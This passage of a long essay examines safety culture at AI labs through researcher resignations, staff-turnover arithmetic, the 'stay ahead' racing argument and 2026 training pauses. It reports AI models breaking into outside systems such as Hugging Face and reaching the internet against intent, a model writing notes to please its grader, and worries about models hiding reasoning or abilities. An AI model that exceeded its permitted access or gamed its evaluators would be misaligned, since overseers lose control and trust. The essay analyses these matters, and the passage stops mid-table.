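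Robinson also explained why he hadn't stayed to argue for a fundamental change in the company's thinking. He thought he should have, but found it next to impossible because everything moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Objecting to a launch also takes time, because somebody has to gather evidence, find allies and meet with a vice-president, and by then the team may be working on the next model. Conviction might make an evaluator willing to do all this, but it wouldn't give her the time.

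OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Mint also quotes the company as saying "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That claim had some basis, since the company had just shelved a planned launch after a model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. But a company can stop for a serious failure and still hurry through launches that seem to be going well, so the reply doesn't settle Robinson's complaint.

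### What a resignation is evidence of

Three people who left OpenAI earlier did so for different reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024 because he had lost trust in the company's leaders to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left that October to write about policy with fewer limits on publishing, and warned that no frontier lab was ready for AGI. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced his exit in January 2025, was terrified by the pace of development and thought that rivals who cut corners would push even a responsible lab to speed up, according to Nolan (2025) in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*.

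In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argued that the first wave of departures was in itself cause for alarm. In his view, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for someone who feared AI and wanted to make it safe, because it had the leading models, talented colleagues and enormous resources. He reasoned that people like Leike would give that up only if the company had really stopped supporting safety work.

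Salib found two other explanations implausible: that the people who left didn't believe in the danger, and that the team had become obsolete. He reasoned that Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to other well-paid work at the company. Even if OpenAI's leaders had honestly changed their minds about the risk, he thought disbanding the team within a year was reckless.

His argument is persuasive about Superalignment, where Kahn's sources independently described the shortage. It is weaker as a general rule, because researchers can leave one good job for another. Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman went to Anthropic before he joined Thinking Machines. Coxon is a stronger counterexample, because he resigned from the lab he considered the most responsible. An outsider therefore can't conclude from a convinced researcher's exit alone that a lab has given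 up on safety.

A better test is whether more slack inside the lab would have addressed the departing employee's complaint. The answers below are judgements, and the people involved might disagree.

| Leaver | Would more slack have met the complaint? |
|---|---|
| Leike | In part. Processors would have helped his team, but he also disagreed with the leadership about priorities |
| Sharma | Unclear, because he didn't name the source of the pressure |
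| Coxon | Only if rival labs had slowed down as well |
| Robinson | Largely, if OpenAI had used the time to bring in people who knew how to plan for rare failures |

Two of the four cases support the claim that conviction needs slack, and Superalignment provides the most detail. But four well-known resignations aren't a fair sample, because a researcher who cares deeply and manages well under pressure has no reason to write a public letter about it. Even if conviction were enough for nine safety teams in ten, most public letters would come from the teams where it wasn't.

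People who stay can be just as worried as those who leave. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job, and so did Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies oversight of AI. According to Nolan's 2026 report, Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Staff who resign may therefore do so because they have savings, another plan, or less hope of changing things from inside, and are not necessarily the most worried.

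Some departures are more believable because the person gave up money to leave. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, although he still had a stake in OpenAI. But a person can sincerely give up a fortune over a danger that he has misjudged.

### Who is left

Even if everyone who left had a different reason, the departures could change a lab by changing who remains. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 staff are convinced that its systems could cause a catastrophe. Each year, 20% of the convinced staff and 10% of the others leave. The lab fills every vacancy, but only one in five new employees is convinced.

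In the first year 8 convinced people and 6 others leave. The 14 replacements include 2.8 convinced people on average, so the number of convinced staff becomes 40 − 8 + 2.8 = 34.8. The same calculation gives 30.5 after two years. In general, if *N* is the number of convinced staff this year, next year's number is

0.8*N* + 0.2 × (0.2*N* + 0.1 × (100 − *N*)) = 0.82*N* + 2

The first term is the number of convinced people who stay, and the second is the number of convinced people among the replacements. Their sum falls until it levels off at about 11. The table shows how much the decline depends on who leaves and whom the lab hires.

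| Assumption | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 34.8 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| Convinced staff leave at 10%, like everyone else | 40 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 31.8 |
| Two new employees in five are convinced | 40 | 37.6 | 35.6 | 31.3 |
| Only one new employee in ten is convinced | 40 | 33.4 | 28.1 | 17.4 |

Over five years, a lab could preserve conviction among its staff about equally well by halving the rate at which convinced people leave or by doubling their share of new hires. If they leave because they lack time and processors, more slack would reduce departures. Conviction would then depend on slack both to be useful and to last.

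The change would affect ordinary decisions. Suppose three staff members, picked more or less at random, review each odd result. When 40% of staff are convinced, the chance that at least one of the three is convinced is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%. After five years on the original assumptions, that chance is about 52%, so almost half of the odd results go to three reviewers who don't fear a catastrophe, even though nobody has relaxed a rule.

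Kokotajlo described a similar effect on opinion at OpenAI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. Each worried person who leaves makes worry a little less normal for the people who stay. But newcomers with other assumptions could add some conceptual slack.

Growth can lower the share of staff who are convinced of catastrophic AI risk even if nobody leaves. According to Obsolete, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 less than a year later. If 40% of the original 770 and 20% of the 930 newcomers were convinced, the share would have fallen from 40% to 29% (494 of 1,700). That is a larger drop in under a year than departures cause in two years in the example.

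The real rates at which safety staff leave are mostly unknown. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August 2024. A team of 30 that normally loses 15% of its members in a year would lose three in eight months, far fewer than the 14 or so implied by his estimate. But Kokotajlo had left in April and didn't give a comparable figure for other staff, and some people continued similar work on other teams. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

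Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage wrote with colleagues in 2019 and 2020, and found that only 5 of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there in late 2024. That is a loss of about 30% a year over five years. The list may count some people twice, and many people leave any young company in five years.

Length of service is an equally poor guide to departures, because fast hiring alone can make someone one of a company's longest-serving employees. Robinson wrote that he was among OpenAI's after three and a half years. If a company doubled in size every year and nobody left, it would be about eleven times as large after that time, and he would have been there longer than about 91% of the staff.

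Departures can also break up teams that took years to build. OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left, and he was arranging to pass some of its projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, according to a Gizmodo timeline. Reassigned staff may continue the same work, but each move risks losing notes and half-finished tools that a hurried team never had time to write up.

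### When a convinced researcher joins a rival

When safety staff leave one lab, another may benefit. Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic didn't change the industry's total conviction. Whether it made the industry safer depends on the formula from the section on slack. Suppose two labs both score 3 for slack, but the first scores 4 for conviction and the second scores 7. If enough worried staff move from the first lab to the second to shift two points of conviction, the conviction scores become 2 and 9.

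If conviction and slack are perfect substitutes, the first lab loses exactly as much safety work as the second gains. If they are perfect complements, the first lab's score falls from 3 to 2, while the second's stays at 3 because a lack of slack was already limiting it. The two labs together are then less safe, even though everyone who moved went to the more careful one. The newcomers would help their new employer only if it also gave them time and processors, perhaps at their urging.

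### Leaving as a way to be heard

Some people who leave have not given up. Coxon ended his thread by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or demand different conditions. According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he was hopeful about agreements between American labs and thought that warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made them more feasible. The post had more than 100 million views. As Fortune (2026) points out, more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, so the size of the audience was the new part.

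An audience that large can pressure a lab in a way an internal memo can't, but its effect is hard to trace. A few days later, Amodei set out a plan to slow the industry down. But he and other Anthropic executives had called for a slower pace before Coxon resigned, and both companies had already paused some training after their models attacked outside systems. Coxon may have sped up the change, or he may have been part of one that was already under way.

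Kokotajlo's departure produced the clearest success. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, although this put his shares at risk, and gave Vox details for the report that led the company to drop them. The terms had existed since at least 2019, and nobody inside the company had managed to get them removed. It helped that the demand was simple and that meeting it took the company almost no time or computing power.

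Public exits may also deter the people a lab most needs. As Obsolete describes, a damning resignation puts pressure on the company but also discourages other people who care about safety from applying. Losing those applicants matters little if the leaders will never change, but it could be serious if they might, as in the row of the table where only one new employee in ten is convinced. This may be why Brundage left so gently. He told his colleagues that OpenAI needed people who cared about the mission, and that speaking up usually has milder consequences than people expect.

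The evaluator would face the same choice if her managers released the model without waiting for her re-run. Her resignation might get press coverage and lead to a better policy for the next launch. But the odd result would still be unexplained, and her replacement would probably need more than four days to explain it.

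## Mission drift: when fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to race

Suppose the manager who refuses the evaluator her four days fears AI as much as she does, and is hurrying because of that fear. He tells her that a less careful rival will release a similar model next week, and that the world will be safer if customers, talent and money come to their own lab instead.

Conviction reduces slack when the manager appeals to it, which is worse than merely achieving little without slack. The formulas for substitutes and complements omit this effect because they treat the two scores as independent. If each extra point of conviction reduces a lab's slack by a point, the lab's safety score stays the same even when the two are perfect substitutes with equal weight. If they are perfect complements, a lab that moves from 5 on each to 7 on conviction and 3 on slack sees its safety score drop from 5 to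 3.

The manager's reasoning has four steps:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Our lab is more careful than its rivals.
3. So our lab must stay ahead of them.
4. So our lab can't afford delay.

Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who publicly agreed with Coxon, similarly wrote that developers continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible developers, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Both motives lead to continued development, so even the people involved may find it hard to tell which one is driving them. Over several years, this could cause mission drift, in which a lab gradually changes what it does or promises while its stated purpose stays the same.

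### Where the argument holds and where it breaks

The argument for racing starts from the premise, which staff at these labs already share, that AI could cause a catastrophe. That premise doesn't favour speed, because a greater danger also makes careful checking more valuable.

The belief that one's own lab is the careful one is harder to assess. Some evidence supports it in Anthropic's case, including the company's high score for written commitments on culture and Coxon's opinion that it was the most responsible company. But if three labs all race because each considers itself the most careful, at least two of them are mistaken. The NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing called its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That description is weak evidence,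 because people rarely describe themselves as unfit for their roles.

Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to about September 2026 and came to run the team behind its internal research tools, thinks the company has a motive to distrust its rivals. If it judged them more charitably, it would find its own speed harder to justify. He published a letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. As *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) summarises his argument, Anthropic's belief that only it will take the right precautions creates "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", which makes it easier to compromise on safety principles.

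While Zarkesh worked at Anthropic, he called its culture a "hive mind", according to ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员*, a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report. After he left, he talked to hundreds of people in AI and the media and decided that he had been "far too cynical" about Sam Altman. He also pointed out that on 22 November OpenAI had published its models' pretraining loss figures, which labs normally guard closely. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text during its initial training. OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

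Still, one generous disclosure is little evidence of how carefully a company launches its models, and Anthropic's founders had reasons for their distrust. Zarkesh may have overcorrected in changing his mind. His point about incentives holds either way, because a lab that needs its rivals to be reckless isn't a neutral judge of whether they are.

Even if a lab really is more careful, staying ahead helps only under certain conditions. Let *q* be the chance that the careful lab is first to build a dangerous kind of system, *a* the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if a rival is. The overall risk is

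*R* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Racing raises *q*, but hurry may raise *a* and *b* as well. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | *q* | *a* | *b* | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful lab doesn't race | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| It races, and hurry does no harm | 60% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| It races, and hurry adds 3 points to both risks | 60% | 13% | 23% | 17% |

In general, if hurry adds *h* to the risk whichever lab comes first, racing makes the world safer only when

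(increase in *q*) × (*b* − *a*) > *h*

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points, so racing is worthwhile if hurrying adds less risk than that. If the rival's risk were 12% instead of 20%, racing would gain only 0.4 points, and a small increase in carelessness would cancel the gain. This illustrates Zarkesh's point about charity.

So the argument can be sound strategy, and it works best when the rival is much more dangerous, when racing changes who comes first, and when the careful lab can go faster without cutting its safety checks. When a lab talks constantly about its rivals' recklessness but never tries to estimate *h*, the argument turns into motivated reasoning, in which people examine a welcome conclusion less critically than an unwelcome one. The evaluator is one of the few people who could help estimate *h*. If managers refuse her the time to explain odd results,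 they won't learn how much danger their hurry is adding.

How long it will take to make very capable AI safe also matters. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. He contrasts this with Dario Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risks very small (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A lab's six-month lead would cover only a tenth of the time if making AI safe takes another five years, but it would be enough if the work takes four more months, and staying ahead could then be the best plan.

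The last step, from staying ahead to refusing delay, is the weakest. A lead is useful for safety because it gives a lab time for checks, so a lab that never uses that time has no more slack than one that is level with its rivals. The manager could reply that delays add up. Ten four-day delays in a year would use 40 days, almost half of a three-month lead. That is a good reason to limit the number of delays and choose them carefully, but not to refuse every one.

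A useful check is to ask the manager what position in the race would make him agree to slow down. If he wants to hurry when the lab is behind because it must catch up, when it is level because the race is close, and when it is ahead because the lead is valuable, the state of the race isn't affecting his decision.

### A promise to pause becomes conditional

Anthropic's policies show how the argument can become part of a company's rules. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards fell too far behind its models' abilities.

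Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that commitment with a narrower one. Anthropic would still delay development and deployment when necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The blog post *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns, Cites Existential Threat* quotes this wording from a report by Axios.

Anthropic defended the change with a version of the stay-ahead argument. In the new policy, it reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would be less able to do safety research. It also promised to publish plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

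The comment *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether Anthropic's leaders would abandon a commitment if keeping it meant falling behind. Anthropic's policy now addresses that question for the commitment to pause. The duty to pause used to depend on the state of Anthropic's safeguards, but under the new rule it also depends on the state of the race.

The new condition may seldom apply for long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a lab leads by three months and considers two months significant. It can pause for one month before the duty lapses. To gain another month, it would have to advance 10% faster than its rival for ten months. If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, the lab gains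 no time, and both are working faster than before. Cutting evaluators' spare days is one of the easiest ways to find that 10%.

A lab can delay even when its policy doesn't require it to, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. But the evaluator can't rely on such delays, because her chief executive is free to decide differently next time.

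OpenAI started with an even more demanding promise. In its 2018 charter, the company worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic added its condition, OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

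Because the charter's promise to stop racing applies only when a rival is careful, a lab that considers all its rivals careless will never have to keep that promise, even if it was sincere. The stay-ahead argument then gives the lab a reason to continue.

### When convinced people change their minds

Mission drift at a lab can happen in two ways. People who fear a catastrophe can come to believe that their fear requires them to race, or the lab can hire so many people who don't share the fear that those who do lose their influence. More careful hiring would help with the second problem but not the first.

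Anthropic is a good place to look for changed minds because its founders have kept so much control. Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing* recounts that the seven founders left OpenAI in December 2020 and started the company the next month. Former employees told Nolan (2026), for the Fortune report *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Some said that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei also played a part.

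Outside investors had less power than usual to push the founders toward profit. For years, venture capital firms declined to invest because they thought Anthropic's structure and fixation on safety made it a bad investment. Shortly before the company's listing, no venture firm owned more than 2% of it, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table*, and one source said Anthropic had aimed for this so that nobody would have outsized control. After the listing, the founders held 50.1% of the votes through a special class of shares. A separate trust can appoint and remove directors, but it is unclear how far it will restrain the founders. Large customers and lenders may influence the company without owning much of it. But if Anthropic has drifted, people who feared catastrophe made or accepted the main decisions.

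The founders had accepted part of the stay-ahead argument from the beginning. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes their belief that leading on safety required building advanced models as well as writing papers. They had a good case, since researchers can't study how a powerful model deceives its testers if they have only weak models. But the models were expensive, and the company needed customers to pay for them.

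NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* summarises the memoir of Ivan Vendrov, a junior employee at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023. Within weeks of joining, he wondered whether the work matched the mission, because the company was prioritising products such as automated customer support to pay for bigger models and more research. He felt instinctively that Anthropic wasn't doing what mattered, but he found his colleagues' arguments very persuasive and wrote, "I can't win any of the arguments". He resigned after about eight months.

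Vendrov reconstructed much of this from memory and warned readers not to take it as a description of the whole company. He also recalled leaders who could be receptive to criticism. His colleagues may have won the arguments because they were right. Still, Anthropic was small then, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, so the arrival of newcomers who didn't fear catastrophe can't explain what troubled him.

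Zarkesh describes a longer change in the same direction. In his account, Anthropic first questioned whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at all. Later it accepted staying near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it became comfortable pushing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more powerful successors. Each position can seem a small step from the one before, just as each damaged O-ring seemed acceptable after the last safe flight. Someone who objected to the first model might have found no single moment to object again.

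The stay-ahead argument can produce these changes without greed, but money makes its conclusion more welcome. The Week's press digest *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?* reports that each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion after the listing and that nearly all of the 5,300 employees had become millionaires. The digest also quotes a former employee who told The Washington Post that many colleagues think it "responsible" for Anthropic to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for the benefit of humanity.

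None of this shows that anyone is insincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their fears, even as a White House official accused the company of fear-mongering for commercial advantage. Sincerity is part of the difficulty, because a sincere executive can argue for speed with a clear conscience and persuade other sincere people, whereas a cynical one might worry that staff would catch him using safety as an excuse.

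A lab needs conceptual slack to notice this drift, and shared conviction may have reduced that slack at Anthropic. Former employees told the NDTV columnist that they found it difficult to contradict the company's view of existential risk to colleagues. Along with Vendrov's lost arguments and Zarkesh's "hive mind", this suggests that people there debate a great deal, but mostly within shared assumptions. All three accounts come from people who left or from a columnist critical of the company, so they probably make Anthropic sound more uniform than it is.

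### When newcomers dilute the convinced

Dilution needs no change of mind. In an invented example, a lab has 500 staff, of whom 60%, or 300 people, are convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. It grows to 5,000 without losing anyone. One in five of the 4,500 new employees is convinced, which adds 900 people. The share of convinced staff is now

(300 + 900) / 5,000 = 24%

The number of convinced people has quadrupled, from 300 to 1,200, while their share has fallen by more than half. Which figure matters depends on the task. A lab with 1,200 convinced people can staff a much larger safety team than one with 300. But if the lab picks three people more or less at random to decide by majority whether to delay a launch, the chance that at least two are convinced has fallen from 65% to about 15%.

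Anthropic has grown at a similar pace. It had about 2,000 employees in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety*. By late November it had about 5,300, so more than six in ten had been there for less than ten months. Most employees therefore hadn't seen how the company handled any difficult launch the previous winter.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five sources can't show how widespread the problem was, and the former employees may have been unusually critical. But their account is what we would expect from the arithmetic, and it is more specific about growth as the cause than most of the public resignations.

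The listing on 19 November added another pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, and closed its first day worth about $1.76 trillion. By the end of the month its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. The prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that it also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The company has to disclose such risks, but the second warning means that safety measures such as the evaluator's four days are now listed among the things that might hurt the share price.

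There is also good evidence against simple dilution. Early staff seem to have stayed. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of the employees Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI. In February 2026 Boris Cherny, one of Anthropic's lead engineers, said that if you took any colleague aside, "the reason they will tell you is to make AI safe".

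Newcomers can also become convinced. Amodei speaks to the staff at length twice a month about trustworthy AI and the wider effects of the technology. If such talks and a few months among worried colleagues persuaded a quarter of the 3,600 unconvinced newcomers in the example, the share of convinced staff would be 42% instead of 24%.

But it is hard to know how far to trust the reasons people give a colleague or a reporter for joining. Someone who applies to a company famous for safety knows what the interviewers want to hear. People can also repeat the company's view of the risk for years without delaying anything because of it. NDTV's columnist points out that Facebook's leaders kept invoking the mission of "connecting people" after the company went public in 2012, while they changed its news feed in ways that spread divisive posts.

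The biggest changes at Anthropic seem better explained by founders changing their minds than by new hires diluting the staff's beliefs. New engineers didn't decide to replace the promise to pause, and the founders are unlikely to have simply lost a struggle over it, since they later controlled the votes. Dilution is more likely to affect smaller decisions that never reach a founder, such as whether a product manager gives up processors for a re-run.

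### The race to the top

Anthropic answers the charge of drift by saying that commercial success serves the mission. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to prove that a careful AI developer can also do well in business, and to get its rivals competing with it on safety. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. It is a better argument than the manager's because it depends on rivals copying the careful lab's habits rather than on the careful lab getting there first.

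*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Amodei on one way this could work. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the risk formula, the race to the top would lower *b*, the danger from rivals, instead of raising *q*.

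The history of safety frameworks gives this some support. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its policy, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Anthropic may have prompted them, although governments were also pressing all three companies at the time. But companies can copy weaker promises just as easily. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had written their rivals' behaviour into their frameworks as a reason to do less.

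thezvi objects that a lab can set an example from second place, or level with the leader, so the race to the top gives Anthropic no reason to push the frontier. By joining the race in capabilities, it also encourages others to run faster. Another critic, the commentator Liron Shapira, argues that the existence of a careful lab makes building such systems look acceptable for everyone, as Albergotti reports.

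Anthropic's best answer is that a lab far behind would lack both the models it needs to study and the influence to get other labs to copy it. That seems right for a lab that is years behind, but it is much less convincing for one that would be six weeks behind.

Zarkesh doubts the mechanism for a different reason. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he wrote that a company can hardly lead its rivals by example once it has alienated them. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly and the labs to develop shared standards. That would address the conflict between the stay-ahead argument and the race to the top, since a company can't easily tell its staff that a rival is too reckless to trust and also expect that rival to follow its lead.

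He also credited Anthropic for attracting altruistic people, for its research and policy work, and for real safety measures, such as using outside evaluators and delaying training. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. A day earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei had argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI. He also claimed that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

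### How to tell drift from learning

A company can also change a rule because it has learned something. Nobody in 2023 knew how labs would measure dangerous abilities three years later, or how close the competition would be. If Anthropic no longer expected to keep its promise to pause, replacing the promise was more honest than leaving it in place for the public to rely on. Staff who saw the promise go unkept would also have learned to ignore the rest of the policy.

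The reply is reasonable, but a lab that had drifted would give the same one. The table lists some evidence that could show whether a lab has drifted.

| Evidence | A lab that is learning | A lab that is drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of changes | Makes some rules stricter and others looser | Mostly loosens the rules that cost time |
| Timing | Changes a rule after new evidence about the hazard | Changes a rule shortly before it would delay a model |
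| Purpose of the old rule | Finds another way to achieve it | Gives it up |
| Reversal | Says in advance what would make it restore the rule | Gives no such condition |
| Rivals | Spends some of its lead on checking | Hurries whether it is ahead or behind |

Anthropic has not moved consistently toward speed. Both moves between Zarkesh's three positions were toward speed, but that would happen a quarter of the time if each move were equally likely to go either way, so the pattern alone proves little. The November delay went the other way. After seeing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI itself, so the company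 could have sped up without deciding to race harder.

Outsiders can't judge the timing of the February 2026 change because they don't know which models Anthropic was training or planning, or whether the old rule would have stopped any of them. If it would have stopped one, the case for drift would be much stronger. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the relevant records once those models were obsolete.

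The old rule's purpose counts more clearly against the company, because the promised pause guaranteed time exactly when safeguards had fallen behind. Plans and risk reports can inform the public and embarrass a careless lab, but they don't give an evaluator four days. Only the conditional delay does that, and it lapses when the race is closest, which is also when time is shortest.

Amodei has written that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an important commitment, but it depends on people changing a belief they have strong reasons to keep. Anthropic could make it firmer by tying it to a specific result. For example, it might say that it would restore the promise to pause if two successive models hid their abilities in tests and researchers couldn't find out why within a month.

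The last row is the easiest to check inside a lab. Whenever a manager refuses a delay because of a rival, he could write down what he expects the rival to release and when. After twenty refusals, someone outside the product team could compare the list with what happened. If most of the rivals' models had arrived by the predicted dates, the fear of falling behind would have been well founded, although that wouldn't prove a delay would have done harm. If only two had, the manager would need a better reason to refuse the evaluator her four days.

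## Where the labs' slack came from in 2026

Between February and November 2026, managers at OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes agreed to wait. They halted training runs, held back models and moved engineers from products to security. Many of their staff had feared a catastrophe for years. If that fear was enough to produce slack, much of the slack should have appeared before anything went wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. They wrote several of these after embarrassing incidents, so they had a reason to stress their foresight.

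### OpenAI's four stops

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could restart. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations then continued under stricter controls, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

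The second stop followed from a written rule. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The leadership makes the decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter controls. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level, judged its safeguards good enough for release, and released it that week.

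On 20 September a model in training reached an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep it off the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report. Training resumed on 1 October with the models offline, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

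On 28 September, during that halt, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

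### Anthropic's earlier start

Anthropic had begun to slow parts of its work months before the summer's incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that in February staff noticed Mythos Preview, a model in training, writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. This was a sign that the model was learning to please whoever graded it. Staff discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version.

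By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn, faster than its staff could check them. Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained a model on its own written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its actual reasoning. They traced the error to faulty settings and found other problems in messy code that had built up over time. Upkeep was falling behind production, which is how the capability trap begins.

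Anthropic responded in April by freezing all changes to these environments for about a month. Staff used the time to rebuild the software and the review process. They flagged more than a tenth of the environments and put each one back only after fixing it.

Also in April, the security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers, between 3% and 8% of the fast-growing company, moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to working on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

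The April date matters because Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes these transfers alongside the summer's pauses, so a reader could easily take the transfers for a response to the incidents. Fortune (2026) also gives the April date.

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting review. In August, less than two weeks before Anthropic disclosed these pauses, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company maintained its guardrails prevented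 the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

The last delay was to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January to improve alignment and protect the model's files from theft. Amodei announced this on 30 November, said that no incident had prompted it, and promised to extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough. Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

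Tech Trenches is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the training starts. The company had already told investors about the delay in October, and it released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The filing makes the delay more believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the company could delay a future model without losing any sales that autumn.

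### What set off each stop

The table sorts the episodes by trigger and matches each to the stage of Hudson's ladder it most resembles.

| Trigger | Episode | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| After harm | OpenAI halts reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Reactive |
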